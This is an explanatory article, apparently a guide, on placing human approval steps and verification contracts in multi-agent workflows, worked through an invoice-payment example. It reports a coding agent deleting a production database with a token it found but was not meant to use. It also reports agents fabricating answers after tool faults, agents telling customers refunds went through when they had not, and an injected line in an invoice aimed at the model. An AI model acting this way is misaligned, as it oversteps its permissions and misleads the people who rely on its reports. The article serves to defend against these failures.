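# Human Checkpoints and Verification Contracts in AI Agent Workflows

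## What checkpoints and verification contracts are

A checkpoint is a point in a workflow where work may not continue until a check succeeds. A verification contract is a written statement of what must hold before a step runs, what its output must satisfy, what evidence must accompany that output to the next step, and what happens if a check fails. Factories, banks and programmers have used versions of both for decades. Organisations now need them for AI agents because one agent's output often becomes another's input, and some steps in these chains pay money, delete data, publish text or run code.

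### Agent workflows, and an example in five steps

An agent is a language model in a control loop. The model receives a goal, calls tools such as a search or a database query, and continues until it judges the task finished (Afoud and Wu, *VReAct*, 2026). An agent workflow is a sequence or graph of steps in which language models, tools and ordinary code pass results to one another.

In a hand-over, a program splits the model's reply into parts and routes each one. One part may go into a database, another may select the next tool, and another may become text in the next model's instructions. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traced these routes through 40 popular open-source agent systems and found that most outputs went only to the program or to other models.

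Suppose a company uses agents to handle 10,000 supplier invoices a month. All figures in this example are illustrative. The company's workflow has five steps.

| Step | What comes in | What goes out |
|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice | A scanned or emailed document | Supplier, amount, bank account, order number |
| Match it to an order | The invoice fields | The purchase order that seems to fit |
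| Propose a payment | The invoice fields and the order | Payee, amount and a sentence of justification |
| Pay | The proposal | An instruction to the bank |
| Notify the supplier | The payment record | An email to the supplier |

In this illustration, 2% of the proposed payments are wrong, or 200 a month. Each wrong payment loses the company $400, so the loss is $80,000 a month if nothing stops them. Having a person review a proposed payment takes 3 minutes, costs $2, and catches 60% of the errors.

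The 2% figure is made up, but it is not far-fetched. *Trustmi says USD $5 billion in payment errors detected* (Bacudo, 2026) reports one vendor's analysis of $240 billion in company payments, in which $1 of every $48 involved an error that the vendor's product had stopped. That is about 2% of the value of the payments, but the percentage of payments with errors may differ, and the vendor benefits from reporting a high figure.

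### Why a wrong output looks like a right one

In one of the 200 wrong payments, the supplier billed $1,200 and the reading agent recorded $1,600. The matching agent found an order for $1,200 from the same supplier and attributed the $400 difference to freight. The proposing agent then wrote that the invoice matched the order, included freight, and was ready to pay. Nothing in that sentence distinguishes it from the justifications for the 9,800 correct payments. Conventional software often fails visibly, with a crash or an error code, but a language model can produce the same fluent text whether or not the facts support it.

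Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, measured how often agents cover over a fault in this way. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and planted a fault in one of the tools. Across 2,100 runs, the agents stated a wrong answer as fact in 6% to 26% of cases, depending on the model. In one run, a file read returned only half the rows, and the agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the right figure was $48,750.

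The type of fault explained more of the variation than the model did. When the operating system refused access to a file, agents admitted in 78% of runs that they could not finish. When a tool returned partial data that looked complete, 38% of runs ended in a fabricated answer. Most of those agents immediately accepted the damaged data as valid and never repeated the call. These rates apply to runs with a planted fault and don't measure how often tools fail in daily use. The pattern is still a problem for anyone who uses the agents' output, because the faults that are hardest to see are also the ones that agents are most likely to carry into their work.

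*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) documents similar faults in 15 real programming interfaces, which programs use to request data from one another. The reply is well formed and the status code indicates success, but the number is wrong. In the paper's tests, agents tended to supply a number even when warned that the data had failed a check. A short instruction that allowed the answer "cannot be determined" cut the rate of wrong answers after a warning from 70.1% to 18.2%.

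An agent can also be wrong about its own actions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied simulated customer-service conversations in which agents told customers that a refund or booking had gone through while the database held no record of it. This "false success" made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tests, but 3% in the telecom tests, where the simulated customer could check the state of the system independently. Advani treats that contrast as a hypothesis because only one domain worked this way and it supplied just 15 cases. In the invoice workflow, a false success would be an email telling the supplier that the money is on its way after the bank has rejected the transfer.

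Asking the model how sure it is offers little protection. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models' confidence was largely independent of accuracy, and consistently higher for their own answers than for a user's. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a case study of six frontier models matching answers to the age of their author, found that three of the six were more confident when they were wrong. Average confidence ranged from about 62 to 88 out of 100 across the models, so a score was a better indicator of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. The task was narrow, and the exact correlations may not carry over to invoices. Still, if a company automatically paid invoices when confidence exceeded 85, payment could easily depend more on which model it used than on whether the model was right.

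### The basic terms

A *consequential step* is one whose effect is hard or impossible to undo, or reaches people or systems outside the workflow. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi et al., 2026) gives the examples of a misconfigured software deployment, a wrong medication recommendation and an unauthorised financial transaction. In the invoice workflow, paying is consequential. Notifying the supplier is too, even though an email costs nothing, because the supplier may act on it. Reading, matching and proposing are not consequential, because the company can run them again and lose only a little computing time.

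A *checkpoint* holds an action in a workflow until a check succeeds. For example, a checkpoint between proposing a payment and making it holds the instruction to the bank. If an accounts clerk decides whether the payment goes ahead, the checkpoint is a *human approval step*. Afoud and Wu set two conditions that help distinguish a real checkpoint from a nominal one: the verdict comes from a component other than the one that produced the work, and the workflow must obey it. A weekly report of payments already made fails the second condition, however carefully a manager reads it. *Agentproof* (2026), a tool that inspects workflow graphs before deployment, found that human approval steps were often missing in a set of 18 workflows.

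An *external measurement* is a check against something the models did not produce, such as a bank ledger, a test run, a proof checker or an instrument reading. The invoice company can use the bank's ledger, which shows whether $1,200 left the account and who received it. The purchase order also qualifies if a human buyer entered it and no agent can edit it.

*Grounding* means making a step depend on a human judgement or an external measurement, not only on model output. The company grounds the notification step if it blocks the email until a program finds the payment in the bank's ledger. A second model that rereads the proposal does not ground the step by itself, because it works from text that the other models wrote. It may also share their tendency to trust a confident tone. When Advani used five models to judge the customer-service conversations, they treated confident closing language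 as evidence that the task was done.

A *verification contract* puts these pieces in writing for a particular hand-over. Between proposing and paying, the invoice company's contract might read as follows:

- Before the step: the invoice number does not appear among past payments, and the purchase order exists.
- Output: the amount equals the order total, and the bank account equals the one on file for the supplier.
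- Evidence: the invoice image and the order record travel with the proposal.
- On failure: the payment waits, and a clerk receives the case with the failed condition marked.

Most teams that delegate work to agents have something like this, but it is unwritten. *Software Delegation Contracts* (2026) describes the usual contract for coding agents as an implicit one that people piece together from a prompt, some access permissions, the behaviour of the test environment and their own reviewing habits. That may be enough for one agent with one attentive user, but in a chain it leaves each agent to rely on the previous one's claims. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that where A delegates to B and B delegates to C, B should verify C's work and obtain proof of it. For the mismatched invoice, the proposing agent would need the order record itself, with its total of $1,200, rather than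 just the matching agent's assurance that an order exists.

### Unchecked, reviewed and grounded output

People often describe a process only as "checked" or "unchecked," which doesn't distinguish three situations that need different repairs: nobody looked at the output, somebody looked and missed the error, or somebody tested the output against a fact outside the models.

Suppose the invoice company sends a random half of its proposed payments to a reviewer. Of the month's 200 wrong payments, 100 never reach the reviewer, who catches 60 of the other 100 and approves 40. That leaves 140 *escaped errors*, wrong outputs that took effect because no check stopped them. They all look the same in the bank statement, but they have two causes. The 100 unreviewed payments escaped because of incomplete *coverage*, the share of consequential outputs that pass through any check. The 40 approved payments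 escaped because of the reviewer's *catch rate*, the share of wrong outputs reaching a check that the check stops. Training the reviewer to a 90% catch rate would leave 110 escaped errors, while sending every payment to the reviewer at the current 60% catch rate would leave 80.

The $1,600 payment shows how a reviewer can miss an error. The clerk has three minutes and sees a supplier the company knows, an order number and a reasonable remark about freight. If the screen shows only the agent's summary, the step is still grounded in the formal sense, because it depends on a human judgement, but the clerk is basing that judgement on the same text that contains the error. A program that compares the proposed amount with the order total would detect the mismatch between $1,600 and $1,200, because the remark about freight does not affect the comparison.

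That comparison also misses some errors. Afoud and Wu state that checks in code generally pass anything that is wrong in a way their conditions do not express. For example, matching the amount to the order will not reveal that the goods never arrived. Similarly, a ledger entry proves that money moved, but not that the company owed it.

*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system in continuous operation since March 2026. Its 4,286 unit tests and 827 governance checks kept passing through most of its silent failures. A person looking at the output eventually caught about 70% of the silent failures. This is one system, described by an independent researcher, but it is a good reason not to treat automated tests as a replacement for people. A check result of "grounded" is informative only when the record also names which fact the check compared.

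### Where the two ideas come from

The checkpoint comes from the industrial *hold point*. A rule of the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, requires documents to mark any mandatory inspection point beyond which work should not proceed without a designated representative's consent. The inspector must be someone other than the person who did the work. Hutchies' *Hold and Witness Points*, from a construction company's quality manual, distinguishes the hold point from the witness point, where an inspector may observe but work may continue. Many dashboards that organisations describe as human oversight of agents are witness points.

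Finance adopted a similar arrangement to guard against fraud as well as error. Under the "maker–checker" rule, one person creates a transaction and another authorises it. The Central Bank of the UAE's *Internal Control Framework* calls this the "four-eyes" principle and describes it as segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures. The Basle Committee's *Framework for the Evaluation of Internal Control Systems* (1998), a draft by an international committee of bank supervisors, warned against letting one person both approve and make a payment. It noted that supervisors reviewing major losses from poor controls typically found inadequate separation of duties among the main causes. The draft also listed approvals separately from verifications and reconciliations, so the distinction between a person's consent and a comparison of records dates back to at least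 1998.

Agents can undo this separation without anyone intending it. PYMNTS's *How CFOs Are Building Approval Controls Finance Agents Can’t Break* (2026) points out that an agent with access to email, procurement and payment systems can collapse decades of financial controls into one identity. Splitting the invoice work among five agents does not restore the control if all five use the same credentials.

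The idea of a contract comes from software. In 1969 the British computer scientist Tony Hoare, building on Robert Floyd's work on flowcharts, set out a logic for proving programs correct. In this logic, each piece of code has a pre-condition and a post-condition. If the pre-condition holds when the code starts, the post-condition holds when it finishes. Bertrand Meyer made this a working practice with the programming language Eiffel, which he conceived in 1985. In his "design by contract", the calling code must meet the pre-condition and the called code then guarantees the post-condition, much as the parties to a business contract have obligations to each other.

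The behaviour of ordinary code is fixed, so a programmer can prove or test its post-condition once and then rely on it. A language model's behaviour varies from run to run and can shift with its input, so Weng and colleagues argue that the post-condition of a model call holds only where the program checks it. *Lean4Agent* (2026) gives each model step a pre- and post-condition and formally verifies that the steps fit together, explicitly assuming that each model does its own step correctly. This verification can expose a badly designed workflow before anyone runs it, but catching an error such as the reading agent mistaking $1,200 for $1,600 requires a check at run time.

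### The order of the work

Setting up these checks works best in a fixed order because each decision limits the next. A team first chooses which steps need a check, then places each check where it can still prevent the step's effect. The placement determines what evidence is available, and so whether a measurement, ordinary code, a second model or a person can do the checking. The team then writes the contract, which has to name the evidence and say what happens on failure. If the checker is a person, the team also has to run the approval so that the reviewer sees that evidence and has time to use it. Finally, the team measures how many consequential outputs reached a check, how many errors the check stopped, and how many correct outputs it blocked.

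## Deciding which steps need a check

A team can only grade the steps it knows about, so the work begins with a list of everything the agents can do, including things no one has asked them to do. PocketOS, a company that makes software for car-rental businesses, lost its production database through an action that an agent was able to take but had not been asked to take.

### A deletion nobody asked for

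On 24 April 2026, a coding agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate version of the system where developers test changes. The agent ran in the coding tool Cursor on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes its task as routine. The agent then hit a credential mismatch. According to Cyber Security News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), it decided, without asking, to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. That volume held the live database. The deletion took nine seconds, and the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage.

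Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, explains how the command got through. The agent found an access token stored on the user's machine. The token gave access to everything in the account, although Railway also offers narrower ones. The agent used it to send one delete command to Railway's API, which ran the deletion immediately. The deletion also extended to the backups, which then looked unavailable. If a person had made the same deletion in Railway's dashboard, Railway would have waited 48 hours before running it, with the option to undo it during that time.

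Railway later recovered the database, and Abdelwahab writes that the customer has all its data back. The OECD record, dated three days after the deletion, still lists significant data loss. PocketOS had no way to undo a deletion made through the route the agent took, so a team grading that step in advance should have called it irreversible. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to its API.

A list of the agent's tools would probably not have exposed the danger, because a single entry such as "run a shell command" might have covered both reading a log file and destroying a company's records. A useful list has a line for each operation and its target, and it includes everything the agent's credentials allow, along with any other credentials it can reach.

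### Listing and grading the steps

The list should cover every tool call, every message and every change of state, such as an edit to a record that later steps will read. For each entry, the team asks whether it can undo the step, how much harm a mistake could do, whether the step affects anyone outside the organisation, and whether the output influences what the program does next. For the example invoice company, part of the list might look like this.

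| Operation | Can the company undo it? | Possible loss | Reaches outsiders? | Steers what happens next? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the invoice image | Yes, by reading it again | Computing time | No | Yes, the fields determine which orders come up |
| Declare that an order matches | Yes, until payment | Computing time | No | Yes, a match sends the invoice on to payment |
| Change a supplier's bank account on file | The record, yes; payments already sent, no | Every later payment to that supplier | Yes, once money moves | Yes, later payments use the new account |
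| Instruct the bank | Only if the recipient returns the money | The amount of the payment | Yes | Yes, it triggers the email |
| Email the supplier | No | Usually small | Yes | No |

No step in the company's workflow changes a supplier's bank account, but the operation is on the list because the agents log in to an accounting system that would let them do it. The PocketOS agent could similarly reach a token its task did not require. The change is also only partly reversible, since restoring the old account number takes seconds but does not recover money already sent to the new one. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), makes the same point about changes that trigger obligations downstream, such as entering into a contract.

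The question about steering is the easiest to skip. Declaring a match does no damage by itself, but if the company sends only unmatched invoices to a clerk, the matching agent's verdict decides which invoices the clerk sees. Under that rule, the clerk would not have seen the invoice behind the mistaken $1,600 payment, because the agent had declared it a match. Any output that determines which items get a check should get a grade at least as high as the step that the check protects.

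Labels that come with the tools can help a team decide which steps need a check. The Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, has four: whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating an identical call is safe, and whether it deals with the outside world. The defaults are cautious, so a tool counts as destructive, unsafe to repeat and connected to the outside world unless its maker states otherwise. But the labels are only hints, and under the specification, client software must not trust them unless they come from a trusted server. They also don't cover how large a loss could be or how a step affects later ones, because both depend on the workflow around the tool.

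Few steps may need close attention. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls from its customers' agents and found that only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Agents that appeared to have some form of safeguard made 80% of the calls, and 73% of the calls appeared to have a human in the loop. A model classified the calls individually, and nearly half of them came from software engineering. A workflow that pays people will have a larger share of irreversible calls. The safeguards may also have missed the irreversible calls, which are few enough that all of them could fall within the 20% that showed no safeguard.

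### Sorting steps into tiers

AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, sorts agents' actions into three tiers:

- **Act alone:** low-risk, reversible actions go ahead.
- **Act and notify:** medium-risk actions go ahead, and an operator knows about them.
- **Wait for approval:** high-risk or irreversible actions need a person's explicit consent.

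AWS recommends writing the tiers as policies at the gateway between the agent and its tools, so that the gateway applies them before the agent can act. If the tiers exist only in a reference document, compliance depends on the agent.

The middle tier is a witness point rather than a checkpoint, and it protects the organisation only if the person notified can still reverse the action. Railway's 48-hour delay makes this possible for deletions. A team that can add such a delay can often move a step from the approval tier to the middle tier, which saves the reviewer's time.

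Singapore's IMDA framework recommends human approval for four kinds of action rather than setting fixed tiers: those that are high-stakes, irreversible, unusual for the agent, or above a limit the user has set, such as purchases over a certain amount. Its example of unusual behaviour is a delivery route twice as long as the median. Checking for unusual behaviour catches actions of a harmless type that have probably gone wrong this time. The AWS tiers have no direct counterpart to this check because they are based on impact and reversibility. Singapore's framework is voluntary, though Conventus Law notes that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents.

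One of the framework's case studies does use tiers. Dayos, a Singapore software company, replaced its internal IT helpdesk system with an agent. It first scored each type of ticket by how severe a mistake would be, how reversible it would be, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Treatment | AWS | Dayos |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts alone | Low-risk, reversible actions | Password resets, access requests and status inquiries (60% of tickets), with an audit of a sample every two weeks |
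| Agent acts and notifies | Medium-risk actions | No such tier |
| Agent waits for approval | High-risk or irreversible actions | Accounting-structure updates and fixes to failed connections (30%) |
| Agent may not act | No such tier | Production deployments, security changes and permission changes (10%) |

Dayos therefore prohibits its agent from taking the kinds of action that AWS would send to a reviewer. The case study reports annual savings of $121,000 in licence fees but no error rates, so it does not show whether Dayos assigned actions to the right tiers. The prohibited tier is still worth copying, because removing a capability that an agent doesn't need takes less work than reviewing its use.

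Any list of steps that need a check will have gaps, so IMDA's remedy is to deny by default any action that no approval policy covers. That rule would have stopped the PocketOS deletion at the gateway, even if nobody had foreseen it, if the gateway had been the only route to Railway. However, the token on the user's machine gave the agent a second route.

Teams also have to decide what assigns the tier at run time. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* advises against using a language model that reads the request's untrusted content. A fraudulent invoice, for example, could include a line telling the model to treat the bill as routine. AWS recommends that fixed rules make the final decision, based on both the type of action and signals from the particular request, such as its frequency, its time of day and any recent anomalies. A model may suggest a tier, which the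 rules then check.

Standing approvals can bypass the tiers unnoticed. In Tencent's coding assistant CodeBuddy, another of IMDA's case studies, an approval to edit files can last for one session, while an approval to run a shell command can be permanent for a project or command. If a later command resembles an approved one but looks riskier, the assistant can request approval again. AWS accepts standing approvals for routine work if each covers a specific command, set of parameters or resource, but advises against any that cover a whole type of operation. For example, a permanent approval for "send a web request" would have covered the PocketOS deletion.

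The tiers in the official guidance don't fully settle which ordinary actions need approval. On its tiering page, AWS allows low-risk, reversible actions to proceed without approval, but on its security page it asks for a reviewer to approve every low-risk write. IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but elsewhere describes requiring approval only for payments above a predefined amount. Neither AWS nor IMDA says how to set that amount.

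### What the EU AI Act requires

Some organisations will also have a legal duty to provide human oversight. The best-known provision is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers only the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, obliges providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. As appropriate, the people in charge must be able to:

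- understand the system's capacities and limits, and watch for anomalies;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure.

Nothing on this list requires a company to hold each action until a person approves it. A stop button would have done little for PocketOS, because the deletion took nine seconds. Article 14 does require a checkpoint in one case, remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on such a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive that rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

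These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027** for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples.
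- **2 August 2028** for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices.

A system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

Paying supplier invoices is not among those examples of high-risk use, so the invoice company probably has no duty under Article 14. It would probably have one if it used the same agents to rank job applicants. Even without that duty, the company still has to decide which payments a clerk should spend three minutes checking.

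### When a check pays for itself

Whether a step needs a check depends on the loss the check prevents and the resources it uses. Let *p* be the probability that an output is wrong and *L* the loss if a wrong output takes effect. Without a check, the expected loss per output is *p·L*.

A check has a cost *c* for every output it examines. If its catch rate is *d*, errors still get through and cost *(1 − d)·p·L* on average. The check may also block correct outputs. If it stops a share *f* of the correct ones, and each of these false stops costs *s* in delay and extra work, that adds *(1 − p)·f·s*. The check is worthwhile when the total with it is lower than the total without it:

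*c + (1 − d)·p·L + (1 − p)·f·s < p·L*

Subtracting *(1 − d)·p·L* from both sides leaves the rule:

***d·p·L > c + (1 − p)·f·s***

The left side is the loss the check prevents, and the right side is the combined cost of the review and false stops.

In the example invoice workflow, *p* is 2% and *L* is $400, so the expected loss is $8 per payment. Ignoring false stops, a $2 review breaks even at a catch rate of 25%, because a quarter of $8 is $2. At the example's catch rate of 60%, the review prevents $4.80 of loss per payment, for a net gain of $2.80. Reviewing all 10,000 payments in a month takes 500 hours and costs $20,000. It stops 120 wrong payments, preventing $48,000 of loss, and the 80 it misses still cost $32,000.

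The review is worthwhile only if false stops cost less than that $2.80 per payment on average. If each false stop cost $25 in phone calls and late fees (also an illustrative figure), the clerk could block up to about 11% of correct payments before the gain disappeared.

The rule also gives a dollar threshold for review, which the official guidance leaves open. Suppose a wrong payment loses its full value, *L*, and that small payments are as likely to be wrong as large ones. A review is worthwhile when the expected loss it prevents, 0.6 × 0.02 × *L*, exceeds its $2 cost, so only payments above about $167 should be reviewed. A $50 payment is just as irreversible as a $5,000 one, so the AWS tiers, strictly applied, would send both to a person, even though reviewing the $50 payment prevents only 60 cents of expected loss.

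But a single threshold is crude, because errors are rarely spread evenly. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 invoices differ from their order in some way, and these contain 120 of the month's 200 errors. The error rate is then 12% in this group and about 0.9% in the rest. Review pays for itself above about $28 for the invoices with a discrepancy, but only above $375 for the others. This is the economic case for IMDA's trigger on unusual behaviour and AWS's signals from the particular request, which both direct reviewers to cases where *p* is high.

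Checks also affect one another's value. If a program that compares amounts has already removed half of the errors, *p* falls to about 1%. Human review then prevents about $2.40 in losses per payment instead of $4.80, assuming the clerk still catches 60% of the remaining errors, and barely covers its cost. A team should therefore apply the rule to each new check using only the errors that existing checks miss.

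### Rare, very large losses

Now suppose, again for illustration, that one invoice in 100,000 comes from a fraudster who poses as a supplier and asks the company to use a new bank account. The company loses $2 million before anyone notices. The expected loss from this kind of error is $20 per invoice, more than twice the $8 from ordinary mistakes, and it depends little on the invoice amount. A $50 invoice with the new account number would go unchecked because it is below the $167 threshold.

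| Illustrative case | *p* | *L* | Expected loss | Prevented at a 60% catch rate | Worth a $2 review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average payment | 2% | $400 | $8.00 | $4.80 | Yes |
| $50 payment | 2% | $50 | $1.00 | $0.60 | No |
| $400 payment, discrepancy with order | 12% | $400 | $48.00 | $28.80 | Yes |
| $400 payment, no discrepancy | 0.9% | $400 | $3.56 | $2.13 | Barely |
| Fraudulent change of account | 0.001% | $2,000,000 | $20.00 | $12.00 | Yes |

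The fraud may also be missing from past records. At 10,000 invoices a month it happens about once every ten months, so there is a 55% chance that six months of records contain no case. A company that estimated its losses from those records would probably leave out the largest one.

Reviewing every invoice to deal with this would cost $20,000 a month. If only one invoice in 200 includes a request to change the bank account, the company has 50 such requests a month, and one in 500 of them is fraudulent. The expected loss is $4,000 per request, which justifies a $20 phone call to a number the company already had for the supplier. The calls would cost $1,000 a month in total. This is a good reason to grade the change of account separately from the payment.

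The rule also treats one loss of $2 million as equal to 5,000 losses of $400. A large company may be able to do the same, but a small company that the $2 million loss would bankrupt should spend more on protection than the expected loss suggests, just as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average.

### When the numbers are unknown

For many consequential steps nobody knows *p*, but a team can still use the rule to calculate how small *p* would have to be for the check to cost more than it saves. Suppose deleting the wrong production database would cost $500,000, and a $2 review would catch 60% of such mistakes. The review is worth its cost unless fewer than one deletion in 150,000 is wrong. A run of *n* deletions without an error shows, with 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 3/*n*, so the team would need around 450,000 clean deletions to justify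 skipping the review. No realistic record is that long, so the deletion needs a check, whatever the true error rate is.

Reversing the rule works less well when *p* is unstable. A new version of the model can suddenly change the error rate. Fraudsters can also change it deliberately. If they learn that payments under $167 get no review, they will send bills for $160. Randomly reviewing some payments below the threshold gives the company some chance of noticing. IMDA's framework lists factors that make errors more likely, including greater autonomy, more complex tasks and exposure to outside data. A team can use these factors to judge which of two steps is riskier, but not to estimate *p* for either.

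The loss can be just as uncertain, and some of it may fall on people outside the company. PocketOS's customers were car-rental businesses that had no part in choosing the agent, and the OECD record includes the disruption to them in the harm. A company that includes only its own losses in *L* will check too little. Any dollar figure for harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, the concerns of Article 14, would be contentious, so the tiers are a better guide than the formula for those harms.

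The catch rate is also uncertain, and it may fall as the number of reviews rises. AWS warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. If the clerk's catch rate fell from 60% when reviewing the 3,000 largest invoices to 20% when reviewing all 10,000, the average review would prevent $1.60 of loss and cost $2.

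## Placing checks along the workflow

If a reviewer catches fewer errors as the number of reviews rises, a company cannot make a workflow safe by checking every step. It has to choose a few places to check, and the best ones depend on how an error moves from one step to the next.

### Why error rates don't simply multiply

People usually estimate the reliability of a long workflow by multiplying the success rates of its steps. If each of ten steps is right 98% of the time, all ten are right about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). This assumes that the steps fail independently, and treating 82% as the share of good results also assumes that one wrong step always ruins the outcome. In practice, later steps repair some errors, and other errors spoil several steps at once.

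Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*, split arithmetic word problems into four stages (extract, set up, compute, format) and planted a wrong value in the first. Each stage saw only the output of the stage before. On their main model, accuracy with the fault was still 37% of accuracy without it, so one wrong step did not always ruin the result. When the three later stages could also see the original problem, the figure rose to 69%, and nearly all of the improvement came from the first stage after the fault. Replacing every word of the problem with a blank removed the benefit. Passing along the full message history was a poorer remedy because the history included the fault.

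A later step can repair an earlier step's error if it has the input that the earlier step worked from. In the invoice example, the proposing agent received a figure of $1,600 and a remark about freight. If it had also received the invoice image, it might have noticed the $1,200. In the experiment, passing along the original input added only about 60 tokens per problem.

The same experiment gives a reason to remove steps before adding checks. With no fault planted, the four-stage pipeline solved 57% of the problems on the main model, while a single call to that model solved 83%. The pipeline also did worse than a single call on two of the other three models. A three-stage version roughly matched the single call.

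Agents that read the same wrong source have little basis for correcting one another. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six arrangements of question-answering agents, built on three models. Average accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 percentage points when the error reached only one agent, and by 16 to 27 points when it was in the input that all the agents shared. The invoice company's supplier file is also a shared source. If it contains a fraudster's bank account, every agent that consults it will accept the account as correct, so a check on changes to the file protects every step that uses it.

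### Where Sherlock puts its checks

The most detailed work on placement is *Sherlock* (Ro, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft and the University of Texas at Austin. Its system decides which steps of a workflow to check, chooses a checker for each, and continues the workflow while the checks run.

To find the vulnerable steps, the researchers ran each workflow normally, then introduced a fault into one step and reran everything after it. They used three types of fault, in proportions taken from an earlier study of real failures. About 53% replaced a step's output with a wrong one, 29% altered its instructions, and 19% removed some or all of the context it had received. A step's vulnerability is the average drop in final accuracy over these faults. The experiment covered more than 100 workflow graphs and 15,000 traces. They set the models' randomness to zero so that chance variation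 would not be mistaken for the effect of a fault.

Final steps were the most vulnerable because no later step can repair a fault. First steps came next, since a misread instruction affects all later work. Middle steps mattered least, except those that merge many inputs. The number of later steps that used an output made little difference.

The placement algorithm follows directly. Given a budget of *k* checks, it:

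1. puts the first check on the final step;
2. puts the second on the first step;
3. ranks the remaining steps by how many inputs they merge, and works down that list until the budget runs out.

This placement gave higher accuracy than even or random placement with the same budget. The complete system improved accuracy by 18.3% on average compared with no checks, though that gain also reflects its choice of checkers.

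The budget matters because checking with a model is expensive. A single checker on a single output raised the cost by up to 53.2 times and the running time by up to 28.9 times, compared with no check. Spending more did not reliably improve the answers. On one tool-use benchmark, Ro and colleagues sampled several answers and had a judge model write out the majority view, which lowered accuracy from 65.8% to 39.7%. Having the same judge pick one of the existing answers raised accuracy to 71.4%.

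The ranking may not hold elsewhere, for two reasons. The main model was a small open Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and stronger models may correct more of the errors passed to them. More importantly, the tests scored only final answers to reasoning, mathematics and coding tasks, so a faulty step counted as harmless if the final answer was still correct. The scores therefore didn't measure harm done along the way, such as a payment to the wrong supplier.

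The invoice workflow starts with reading the invoice and ends with emailing the supplier. With a budget of two checks, the algorithm would check those two steps and leave the payment unchecked. A third check would go to the proposal, which merges the invoice fields with the order, and only then would the proposal itself be checked before the bank received it. Since a workflow that acts on the world has several consequential steps, a team can keep the logic of the algorithm by treating each of them as a final step and placing a check immediately before it.

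### Early checks and late checks

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, give nearly the opposite advice, which is to prioritize checking the earliest hand-over. They changed 346 figures in the output of the first agent in a four-agent financial reporting pipeline. The second agent computed ratios from the figures, the third wrote a narrative, and the fourth reviewed it without access to the source documents. A model looking for suspicious claims found 72.0% of the wrong figures in the first agent's output, but only 50.9% in the final report. A wrong cost of goods is easy to compare with a filing, but once another agent has turned it into "costs rose 8.3%", someone has to work backwards to find the error.

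They then added a program that matched the figures against reference values. When the program ran after every hand-over, 16.2% of the planted errors remained in the final report, compared with 58.4% when it ran only at the end and 60.7% with no check. The check after the first hand-over alone caught 75.4% of the errors.

Late checks are more useful than these numbers suggest. The program at the end could flag an error but not correct it or hold the report, so it was a witness point. In a separate test, a similar program still found 67.1% of the planted errors in the final text, and a checkpoint that held those reports would have stopped those errors. The last hand-over caught only 10.7% of the planted errors, but earlier checks had left only 24.6% for it to catch. Every error also started in the first step, which favours a check placed right after that step.

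The two studies fit together if we consider both how many errors a check can reach and how visible those errors are at that point. Suppose that 120 of the invoice company's 200 monthly errors arise when an agent reads the invoice, and the rest arise later. A check right after reading catches 80% of those 120 errors, or 96. A check just before payment can reach all 200 but catches only half, or 100. Each check alone catches about the same number, but together they catch 148 if the late check still catches half of the errors that remain.

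Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems back to the first fault that led to the failure. In the main group of 88 runs, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 37 of those runs, the fault came before the step that human labellers had called decisive, often because the plan or an early fact sheet already contained the wrong assumption. A language model did the tracing, and nobody has measured how well it agrees with human annotators on this task. The sample also leaves out early errors that later steps repaired, because those runs succeeded.

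The study found that in 72% of the failed runs, evidence in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the contradiction and carried on. A late check can therefore still work well if it goes back to the early evidence. For the $1,600 payment, that means reopening the invoice and the order, and giving no weight to the statement that they match.

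### How the arrangement of agents changes the risk

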